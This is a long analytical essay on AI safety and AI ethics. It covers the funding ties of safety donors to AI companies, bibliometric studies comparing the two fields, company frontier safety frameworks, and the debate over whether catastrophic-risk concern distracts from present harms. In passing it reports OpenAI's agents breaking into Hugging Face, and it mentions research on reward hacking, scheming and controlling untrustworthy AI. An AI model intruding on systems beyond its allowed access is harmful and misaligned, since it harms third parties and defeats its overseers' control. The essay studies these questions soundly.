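Scarcity explains why researchers accept company money, and if anything it makes influence more likely, because a researcher with few possible funders has more to lose by displeasing one. Public funders also influence research. The National Science Foundation cancelled grants in 2025 because their subjects no longer fitted its priorities, which is a more open form of control than anything Facebook is known to have tried in Munich.

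### AI safety and its donors

The same questions apply to AI safety, where one grantmaker supplies most of the outside money. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the field reproduces itself in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", which first circulated in 2023. They examined web forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research and prize competitions, and they argue that these form a loop. A student reads about catastrophic risk on a forum, gets advice from a careers charity, enters a contest whose judges share the charity's assumptions, and joins a funded organisation that then writes for the next student. Members later take jobs in companies, universities and government, and bring their shared assumptions with them.

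Bo and colleagues cite this work among criticisms that safety's ties to effective altruism have encouraged people to think alike and excluded outsiders. The work describes selection in detail, explaining how donors could end up with a field that agrees with them without pressuring any grantee. It doesn't show that anyone's conclusions changed, and the order of events suggests that many did not, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom had published their arguments before Musk or Moskovitz gave the subject substantial money. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom AFP interviewed at an effective altruism conference, said that without those pioneers nobody would take the issue seriously today, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Someone who thinks the pioneers were right could still worry about a field that hires mostly people who agree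 with them.

The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* makes a cruder version of the selection argument, that Silicon Valley's rich backed the movement partly because it gives them a moral excuse for getting richer. That may explain why some of them liked the movement, but it isn't evidence of whether a given paper on AI control is any good.

The more serious charge concerns AI companies' shares. Williams argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (November 2026) that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and that "humanists" should take the lead instead. The personal ties are easy to document. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving's predecessor, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for one effective altruism conference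 in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined.

The financial ties have grown quickly. Anthropic went public in the autumn of 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which made its founders' charitable pledges worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company is also putting 5% of its shares into its own fund. The fund will be a wholly owned company rather than a foundation, so it won't have to pay out a minimum each year or file public tax returns, The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports. Anthropic has said it will report on the fund's activities.

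Sources disagree about how much of Coefficient's existing money depends on Anthropic. Bass (2026), a critic writing on X, alleges that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, holds over $7 billion in Anthropic stock, making up most of its portfolio. Nobody has confirmed the figure, but it could be right. Forbes put the couple's stake at $500 million in early 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion. If they sold none of it, the stake would have been worth about $12 billion at the listing price, or $6 billion if later share issues had halved their percentage. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* estimates that the $500 million was only part of a larger holding. Good Ventures had about $10 billion in late 2025, so $7 billion on top of that would be a large minority of its assets, not a majority. Still, Anthropic's shares no longer seem minor to Coefficient's budget,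 as they did a year ago.

Bass then claims that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is "on Anthropic's payroll". That does not follow, because money from a donor who owns Anthropic shares is not money from Anthropic, and the donor may not care whether a grantee's report moves the share price. The milder, legitimate worry is that an evaluator relying on such donors has a reason, perhaps one its staff never think about, to avoid a finding that would ruin Anthropic.

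The best-known investigation by a Coefficient grantee is a poor example of this, because its subject was OpenAI. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes how the chief scientist of Redwood Research and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Moskovitz and Tuna own part of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and no part of OpenAI. Any bias from their shares would have been against OpenAI. A better test would be whether the same evaluators are gentler with Anthropic when its models do something comparable.

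Critics on the right make the opposite complaint. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* traces links between safety donors and "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026. In the letter, 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. Encode AI, one of the two groups that helped organise it, gets money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic.

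This is hard to reconcile with the idea that shareholders buy silence. Bass replies that Anthropic secretly wants regulation because it would hurt competitors more. But if gentle and harsh treatment of Anthropic both count as evidence that donors are protecting it, no behaviour could count against the theory. Its proponents should say in advance what a grantee free of the donors' interests would do.

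### What Coefficient's rules cover

Coefficient's October 2026 policy of giving its AI shares to the Against Malaria Foundation addresses a real conflict of interest. If Coefficient kept the shares for its own programmes, its staff would have more to spend whenever an AI company's value rose. Under the policy, the gain pays for malaria nets. But the policy covers only Coefficient's own investments, not shares that Moskovitz and Tuna hold or gifts that Anthropic's founders may make from theirs.

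Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to keep a list of relevant relationships and financial interests and update it at least once a year. Depending on how serious a conflict is, the legal team can have it disclosed to those who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or remove the person from the investigation. Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list, and they must disclose any gift worth more than $50. These are sensible rules for preventing employees from favouring friends, but the published policy has no equivalent for donors, so it does not require disclosure of a donor's stake in an AI company.

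Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", TNW reports. Most of the roughly $7 billion Coefficient has directed since 2014 did come from Facebook shares. Donors could make his claim easier to check by publishing how much they hold in AI companies. Grantees that evaluate those companies could print the figure in their reports, as authors in medical journals do.

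Disclosure would not prevent people from adapting to suit funders before they receive any money. Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell, who studies non-profits, told The New Indian Express that they "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is". On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems* warns that groups may be disingenuous to win gifts from Anthropic's staff. Another post there, *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, argues that these employees will tend to favour similar groups without being told to, because they share a workplace, friends, advisers and a financial interest. It concedes that Anthropic employs thousands of people with different opinions, some of whom may fund the company's opponents, and claims only that they will agree enough to affect which groups grow.

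Applicants also guess what donors want. In the discussion under *lukeprog's quick takes*, one participant considered the possibility that Good Ventures would not fund right-of-centre policy work. The participant thought that a donor may decline to fund work it disagrees with, but that one this important to a field should say so plainly, so that other donors can fill the gap and people can plan their careers. The same applies to any subject a dominant donor avoids. If the donor doesn't say what it won't fund, applicants may avoid much more than it would have refused.

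### How to tell selection from influence

A study of funders' influence has to record what researchers thought before they were paid. For example, if a company funded 20 of 100 researchers who work on hiring software, investigators could survey all 100 before the grants and again two years later on whether they favour better testing over a ban.

| | Favour testing, before | Favour testing, two years later |
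|---|---|---|
| 20 with company grants | 16 (80%) | 17 (85%) |
| 80 without | 34 (42.5%) | 34 (42.5%) |

Of the 42.5-percentage-point gap in the later survey, 37.5 points existed before anyone was paid. The other five points could reflect the company's influence, but they represent one person, who might have changed their mind anyway. Someone who saw only the later survey might attribute the whole gap to the company's money. The Abdallas' count and the 59% figure provide even less information about influence than the later survey alone, because they do not record opinions.

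Before-and-after surveys can miss some of a funder's influence because some applicants will already have changed their plans to suit the funder. It would be better to compare applicants who only just won a grant with those who only just missed one, since the two groups should be alike in most respects except the money. The UK's Alignment Project, which gets some of its money from OpenAI, funded 60 of 101 full proposals. If it released the scores, researchers could compare the papers of applicants just above and just below the cutoff. With perhaps ten people on each side, they could detect only a large effect, so several programmes would have to pool their records to reveal smaller ones.

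To separate the effect of who provides the money from the effect of having it, a pooled fund could choose its projects first and then draw lots to decide which donor pays for each. Researchers would be told whether their sponsor was a company, a foundation or a government. Readers who did not know the sponsor would then judge how critical each paper was and what it recommended. Because the sponsors were assigned by chance, any consistent difference between their papers would reflect the sponsors' influence.

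Findings are easier to compare if everyone answers the same question. One could give sixty teams the same hiring software and the same applicants' records, tell half of them that the vendor is paying and half that a civil rights group is, and ask each whether the software discriminates. Teams would have plenty of room to lean one way or the other, because there are real disagreements about how to handle missing data and small groups, like those in New York's audits. This experiment would miss the slower influence of a career spent on one donor's grants, but it would give AI ethics the kind of evidence that medicine already has.

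Unplanned changes in funding can also help show whether funders influence research. When FTX collapsed in 2022, many AI safety groups lost promised grants for a reason unrelated to their opinions. If their work then moved towards the interests of whichever donors replaced FTX, and the work of similar groups without FTX money did not, that would be good evidence of influence.

Anthropic's listing offers a better chance, because researchers can prepare for it. According to KSL, many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. To study how the new money affects AI safety research, researchers could record now what each group works on, what it has said about Anthropic and what it plans to do next. Some groups will already have begun to adjust, so this record will be a less reliable baseline than one from 2024, but a baseline will be even harder to reconstruct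 after the spring.

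## What published research and company safety frameworks cover

Researchers have compared AI ethics and AI safety by counting published papers, and the results depend heavily on what they count as safety. Major conferences published about as many safety papers as ethics papers between 2020 and 2025 if safety is defined broadly, but nearly twice as many ethics papers if it is defined narrowly. Even on the narrow definition, there were more safety papers than ethics papers in the last year of that period. Most of the safety papers test existing models, whereas AI companies' safety frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes.

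### How often researchers in the two fields work together

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences, including FAccT, AIES and the main machine learning and language processing meetings. They searched these for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". In a trial, the search also picked up about half of the unrelated papers, so they used a language model to check each title and abstract and discard papers mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

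Each paper's field also depended on which search terms it matched. A paper that matched only safety terms counted as pure safety, one that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and one that matched both as mixed. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed. Authors were classified in the same way, based on their papers.

Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of co-author links that join two people in the same field. The share was 83.1%, and they concluded that more than four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

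Their own table contradicts this. The calculation covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them are mixed. Every link between the two sides must also involve a mixed author, because a paper shared by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would make at least one of them mixed.

The published percentages make sense if Roytburg and Miller put each mixed author on one side or the other. They report that 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety author stay within safety, and that 68.2% of those involving an ethics author stay within ethics. So of every 1,000 collaborations involving a safety author, 735 stay inside safety and 265 cross over. If those 265 are the remaining 31.8% of ethics authors' collaborations, ethics authors have 833 in all, of which 568 stay inside ethics. The overall share is then:

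**(735 + 568) ÷ (735 + 568 + 265) = 83.1%**

This matches the published figure exactly and rules out a third group. It therefore seems that 83.1% measures how often people collaborate with others who lean the same way, and about half of those people have published on both subjects.

The result is still well above what Roytburg and Miller got when they shuffled the labels at random. But some of the excess comes from the method, because co-authors get their labels partly from the papers they wrote together. Shuffling breaks that connection, so comparing the result with shuffled labels doesn't correct for it. Roytburg and Miller also didn't compare safety and ethics with other neighbouring specialities, such as computer vision and speech recognition, so their study can't show whether 83.1% is unusual.

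They also describe the links between the fields as fragile. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains that connect safety researchers to ethics researchers. When the field labels were randomly reassigned, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence on a few people is a feature of the whole network. The distance between the fields also looks like a feature of the whole network. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other through five co-author links or fewer, against 21.5% expected by chance, but the figure for pairs of ethics researchers is even lower, at 15.0%.

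### How often papers discuss the other field

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety can engage with each other's work without writing papers together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) looked for such engagement in 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES and 1,780 safety papers. The safety papers include preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, which Roytburg and Miller left out. A language model rated how seriously each paper engages with the other field and how far it brings the two fields' concerns together.

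By these ratings, 95.4% of the papers neither engage with the other field nor combine its concerns with their own. 72 papers combine the concerns without discussing the other field's positions, 59 combine them and also engage constructively with the other field, and 32 mainly reject the other field's view. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

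Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the largest group "disengagement" and describe it as deliberate refusal, but their ratings cannot show that anyone refused. Someone who proposes a better bias test for loan decisions may have no reason to mention loss of control. The ratings are also rough. When the two researchers rated 272 papers themselves, their ratings agreed only moderately with the model's at first. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, so the second comparison was not independent. Even a good many errors would not change the 95.4% figure much, but they might change the count of 59 substantially.

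### Which field publishes more

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) counts 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences and uses language models to sort them by title and abstract. It draws on Black studies to argue that the prevailing idea of catastrophe leaves out harm to Black people.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
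| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |

Safety's share of all conference papers grew thirteenfold, mostly after 2023, while ethics' share rose by about a third. These counts cannot show whether ethics would have grown more without the growth in safety research, a question that is part of the dispute over which harms deserve attention.

Safety had only 69 more papers than ethics in 2025, a lead that could disappear under slightly different judgements about which papers to count. The least reliable step in the sorting was deciding whether safety or ethics was important enough to a paper for it to count, and a second language model disagreed with the first on 15% of the papers it checked. Safety's lead is much firmer at the seven machine-learning and language conferences, with 1,255 papers to 836. Over all six years, though, there were 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

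Silva and Oduro define safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They put work on the reliability of ordinary AI systems in a separate class, and count work on bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of the most capable models. They chose this definition because company safety frameworks use a similar one.

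The choice makes a large difference. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 papers that were in both their collection and Roytburg and Miller's, and compared the labels. The labels matched for 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, but for only 27% of those they called safety. Silva and Oduro had put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning.

An earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), used a very broad definition of safety. It examined 383 safety papers, mostly peer-reviewed, that the researchers had found by November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, and only a few papers discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is much broader than the fear of extinction and resembles ordinary safety engineering. But this resemblance partly reflects their search terms,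 which included "robust" and so brought in papers on noisy data by people who may never have thought of themselves as safety researchers. A narrow definition has a different problem, because it excludes much of the work on current harms.

### Methods, harm to people and race

The two fields use very different evidence, as Silva and Oduro's figures show:

| Share of papers using | Safety | Ethics |
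|---|---|---|
| Automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety researchers are far less likely than ethics researchers to learn what happened to people who used a system. But even in ethics research, only about one paper in ten studies people, and one in twenty uses evidence from a system in use. Critics who fault safety research for relying on automated tests could make a similar but milder complaint about ethics research.

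Silva and Oduro also found that 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Some of this gap comes from their rules, which did not count catastrophic risk alone or a general mention of "harmful content" as harm to people. An abstract about stopping a model from helping to start a pandemic could therefore count as mentioning no harm. The figures still show that safety abstracts seldom name a particular group that might be hurt.

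Only eight of the 2,182 safety abstracts mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. In ethics, 77 abstracts name them, which is 1.8% of the total. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that sending research on bias to the ethics class partly guarantees this result. They offer three measures that, they say, do not depend on the classes:

- **How often safety papers mention race.** This plainly does depend on the classes, since most papers on racial bias had already gone to ethics.
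- **The words authors use.** Only 3 of the 254 abstracts that focus on race describe the harm in safety terms. But "bias" and "fairness" count as ethics words, and an abstract on racial bias can hardly avoid them.
- **Where the papers appear.** Three ethics conferences published 2.5% of all the papers but 55% of those that focus on race. The four machine-learning conferences, which published most of the safety papers, had only 30 of the 254.

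The last measure is the strongest. It is good evidence that machine-learning conferences publish little on race, and that someone who follows AI research only through them will rarely come across the subject. It is weaker evidence about safety researchers, because most people who publish at those conferences work on neither safety nor ethics.

### What AI companies publish

AI companies do much of their safety work without presenting it at conferences, so two other studies started from the companies. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. It covers only large-scale accidents and misuse, so it leaves out most of AI ethics.

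Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving human feedback, which means training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Another 19 were about understanding what happens inside a model, ten about robustness and nine about tests for dangerous abilities. Only one involved building small examples of deceptive AI to test remedies on. None was about controlling AI systems that their developers cannot trust, the subject Redwood Research works on.

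Human feedback makes a chatbot more useful and less likely to insult a customer, so a company has a commercial reason to pay for that research even if it cares little about catastrophe. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to remain less interested in deceptive test models, the risks of many AI systems interacting, and systems that are safe by design. They thought progress in these areas might depend on money from governments or philanthropists.

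*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers bias and other present harms. The Omidyar Network was one of its funders. The researchers gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

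Company research increasingly focused on work done before release, especially alignment and testing, and left bias mostly to academics. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They found such words in 4% of the companies' papers and concluded that companies severely neglect these risks.

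The universities did little better on this measure, at 6%. Both percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, many of which are about making models work better and have no reason to discuss medical risks. The contrast is clearer on particular subjects. Universities published 53 papers on medical uses, compared with the companies' nine, and 53 on misinformation, compared with eight, although they published only 2.3 times as many papers overall.

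Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies know the most about how people use their products but have the least reason to publish what goes wrong, while outside researchers would publish it but lack the records. That is plausible, but a count of papers can't show whether a company ignored a harm or studied it privately. Delaney and colleagues explain that companies also have other reasons not to publish. A paper might help competitors or teach attackers how to get past a safeguard, and sometimes staff don't want the trouble of writing one.

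This gap in the evidence may be growing. Strauss and colleagues found signs that several institutions published less in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. They also left out system cards, the reports that companies issue with new models. DeepMind's responsibility unit could spend a year testing Gemini without adding to any of these totals.

### What triggers action under a company safety framework

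A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for dealing with dangerous abilities in its models. The company typically names a capability threshold, tests its models against it, and promises stronger safeguards or a halt if a model reaches it. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

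METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the dangers that twelve companies' frameworks cover. Grouped by subject, they come to:

| Danger | Frameworks that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks or malware | 11 |
| AI that automates AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control or dangerous autonomy | 5 |
| Manipulation of people | 2 |
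| Discrimination | 2 |

These figures are for December 2025, and companies revise their frameworks often. For instance, METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, but METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1.

Cohere and NVIDIA are the two companies that include discrimination. Cohere lists illegal discriminatory outcomes among the harmful outputs it wants to prevent. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sets out NVIDIA's framework, which lists discrimination "at scale" alongside cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation. But according to METR, neither company's framework has capability thresholds or conditions for halting a release, so neither company says how much discrimination would stop one.

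NVIDIA scores a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and uses the highest of the three scores. A model that scores 5 needs approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. The score depends on what the model can do and where it will be used, not on whether it treats groups unequally, although Silva and Oduro present the process as mandatory review of discrimination. A narrow program that ranks job applicants could score much lower and never reach the committee. NVIDIA says it is not currently developing any of the frontier models that would automatically score 5.

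NVIDIA also scores individual hazards by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability (how hard the hazard is to detect and predict). Severity is the sum of a score for how long the harm lasts and a score for how suddenly it starts. A permanent harm that strikes at once gets 2 + 2 = 4, but one that builds up gradually gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Discrimination in hiring usually builds up one rejected applicant at a time, so this formula would rank it below a sudden harm that scores the same on everything else.

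A company that leaves discrimination out of its safety framework may still deal with it elsewhere. Microsoft's framework does not cover it, but the company's Office of Responsible AI writes company-wide rules. The omission matters more as governments rely on these frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislation now uses them as a source and point of reference. Illinois will require auditors to check whether large developers follow their own frameworks, but only for catastrophic risk.

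American regulators already use a threshold for discrimination in hiring, the four-fifths rule, so writing one for AI models would not be hard. Applying it to a general chatbot would be harder, because one employer might use the chatbot to rank applicants and another to write advertisements. Before release, the developer would have to choose a test that predicts how the model will treat people in thousands of uses.

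### Near-term ethics, long-run safety and work that is both

The common view that AI ethics deals with near-term harms and AI safety with long-run ones is mostly right about ethics. In Silva and Oduro's count, 42% of ethics papers are about fairness and discrimination and another 23% are about privacy and surveillance, both problems with systems people already use.

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72% of the 2,182 safety papers, and researchers can do all three on current models. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about biological risk, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or the control of untrustworthy AI. This low share is surprising because Silva and Oduro defined safety around such dangers. The most theoretical branch, which studies idealised rational agents, made up about six of the 34 safety papers in 2020 but under 1% in 2025.

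The count of 28 probably understates the interest in catastrophe. Silva and Oduro excluded conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where some tests for dangerous capabilities may appear, and they assigned each paper only one main topic. Some safety researchers may also do work that applies to today's models because they want to be able to recognise a scheming model later, without saying so in the abstract.

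The company frameworks do not fit the division neatly either. They deal with catastrophes, but these may not be far off. Nearly every company lists cyberattacks, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face by the summer of 2026.

Some work belongs to both fields. Several papers in Silva and Oduro's collection found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make a model behave well, harmed speakers of African American English. These safety measures had caused discrimination. Because the papers were presented as ethics research, a safety researcher looking for the side effects of a filter could easily miss them.

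Safety and ethics researchers also both study human values. Safety researchers develop ways to train a model on people's preferences, and ethics researchers ask whose preferences it should learn when people disagree. Among the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh credit with bridging the fields, 31% deal with moral reasoning and 25% with learning what people want. Each subject appears in about 10% of the disengaged papers. Other bridging papers deal with whether developers should let anyone download their models. Doing so makes misuse harder to prevent but leaves less power with a few companies.

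The two fields have worked together much less on engineering. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a mathematical proof that training a system to be both robust and private is harder than training it to be either alone. A medical system may need to be both, because attackers could try to fool it and its training data could expose patients. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with robustness against attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

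## Whether concern with catastrophic risk displaces concern with present harms

Safety research has grown faster than ethics research since 2020, and some ethics researchers think this has come at their field's expense. The best evidence against them comes from large survey experiments on public opinion, in which people who read about AI wiping out humanity did not consistently become less worried about bias or job losses. There is much less evidence on whether donors and governments would have done more about present harms if they had worried less about catastrophe.

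### The distraction argument

The complaint that concern with catastrophic risk distracts from present harms is older than ChatGPT. Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". A Nature editorial made much the same argument in 2023, when governments had begun to discuss the risk of human extinction from AI.

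A parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and if it spends them on machines that might escape control, it has fewer left for hiring programs. This argument does not assume that catastrophe is impossible or that anyone is acting in bad faith. Companies may prefer the focus on future systems, because rules about those systems cost them little today, while rules about biased hiring programs affect products they already sell.

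A committee of the UK House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports this warning and objects that even a focus on immediate harms can miss AI's effects in poorer countries. It gives the example of Kenya, where misinformation was already a serious problem before large language models.

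*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and asks for evidence for each. In one version, talk of extinction makes AI look powerful, which attracts hype and investment and so draws attention away from the harm AI does now. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT brought in the investment and the investment led to the fear. In another version, technology executives' warnings give them a large part in the debate. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms, but questions whether they owe their prominence to talk of extinction. The heads of the largest AI companies would probably have had lawmakers' attention anyway.

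Few researchers make the distraction argument in their papers. Of the 1,775 ethics papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined, 26 mainly rejected the safety field's way of seeing the problem, for instance by arguing that people who fear losing control of AI assume it works better than it often does. Only six of 1,780 safety papers rejected the ethics field's view in the same way. The dispute may be more heated on social media and internet forums, which their count excludes.

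### Gebru and Torres on the roots of AI safety

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more radical criticism in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). They ask why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all, and attribute the effort to a group of overlapping beliefs that the acronym stands for: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live far in the future.

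Gebru and Torres trace the values behind these beliefs to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They say the movement talks about "safety" and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. If they are right, AI safety not only competes with AI ethics for money but also helps justify building the harmful systems.

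Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, advice that does not depend on this history. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) explains their argument that a system with undefined uses cannot be safe. Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays because they know its purpose and can list the ways it might fail, but nobody can write such a list for a system meant to do anything. Developers can reply that they test general models for particular dangers, such as helping someone make a nerve agent. However, good results on those tests are weak evidence about uses that nobody thought to test.

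The historical argument is easier to dispute. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether a label for such a loose collection of beliefs is informative. Someone who gives a tenth of their salary to buy malaria nets may have little in common with someone who hopes to live forever. The origin of an idea is also poor evidence about whether it is true. Whether an AI agent would resist being switched off depends on how the agent works, not on what the first people to worry about it believed about race. Origins may still help explain what a movement overlooks, and safety papers almost never mention race.

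There is better evidence that people who worried about safety helped to build the technology. In a largely admiring leader, republished by the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, The Economist says that effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic and probably sped up AI by increasing competition. That would be a more serious failing than distraction, since faster progress may bring both the present harms and the catastrophe sooner.

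### The case from scale and neglect

Yáñez-Richards (2026) explains in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* that effective altruists look for causes that are large, neglected, and possible to make progress on. Many of them think catastrophic AI risk meets all three conditions.

The argument from scale works even for someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%. If the true figure is only 0.1%, the expected loss among the eight billion people now alive is still eight million lives, and research that removed a hundredth of the risk would save 80,000 in expectation. Some effective altruists also count the future generations who would never exist, which makes any present harm look small. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature's editorial,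 sums up a more modest version of the argument, that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention.

The main problem with the calculation is that nobody knows the numbers. A donor can check whether an audit led a company to reduce its error rate for darker-skinned women, but not whether a grant removed a hundredth of the risk of extinction. Critics used to add that the danger was too remote to study. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, quote the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about the danger to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That comparison has been much less convincing since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

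The argument that AI safety is neglected has weakened. Outside grants for AI safety now seem to exceed those for AI ethics, and Coefficient Giving has more money than its staff can give away. A donor who cares about neglect should therefore ask whether the next million dollars would do more good in AI ethics. Safety donors can answer that half a billion dollars a year is still very little to spend on a danger to everyone alive, but that is again an argument from the scale of the risk.

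### Whether engineers can use ethics research

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that some people in AI safety dismiss AI ethics as "non-technical". The complaint has some substance, because an engineer can reproduce a case of reward hacking, change the training and see whether it happens again, while a principle like "respect human dignity" doesn't specify anything to measure. Product teams have found that even a narrower demand for fairness may come without a target score.

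Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's figures offer a little support. Among the papers that engage with the other field or combine its concerns with their own, 42% to 50% discuss discrimination and toxic content as a risk, depending on the type of engagement, but only 18% to 25% offer ways to make systems fairer or more inclusive. In the remaining papers the two shares are much closer, at 35% and 30%. These differences were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

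Ethics researchers have developed tools that engineers can use, including tests for bias, datasheets that describe training data, and model cards that explain what a model is for and where it fails. They have also studied the mathematics of trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. When their advice is hard to program, it may be because it concerns a decision that only people can make, such as whether a court should use risk scores at all.

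Safety researchers face the same difficulty when they try to make AI follow human values. People disagree about values, and some papers that reject the other field's approach question whether anyone can combine conflicting values into a single training target. The complaint therefore applies better to vague advice in either field than to AI ethics as a whole.

### Proposals to join the two agendas

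In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue that people concerned with AI's near-term and long-term effects have reasons to use each other's work. Those worried about the distant future should care about today's policies and collaborations, because these could affect what happens later. Long-term forecasts and contingency plans could also help people working on today's problems. For example, a regulator that learns to investigate hiring software now will have staff who know how to question an AI company when its systems are more dangerous.

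Prunkl and Whittlestone think the labels "near-term" and "long-term" create some of the conflict, because they run together four separate choices:

- **Capabilities:** whether to study current systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether to study immediate effects or effects far in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether to study well-understood problems or speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** whether to study effects of every size or mainly the very large ones.

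A hiring program in use today would have long-term effects if it kept a group out of good jobs for decades. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that such problems get neglected because they belong to neither camp. They also show how the labels "near-term" and "long-term" lead people to argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument never assumed it would come soon.

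*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms might also make a catastrophe more likely. If AI-generated falsehoods could leave people so distrustful that they ignore official advice in a pandemic, someone who cares only about catastrophe would have a reason to fund work on misinformation.

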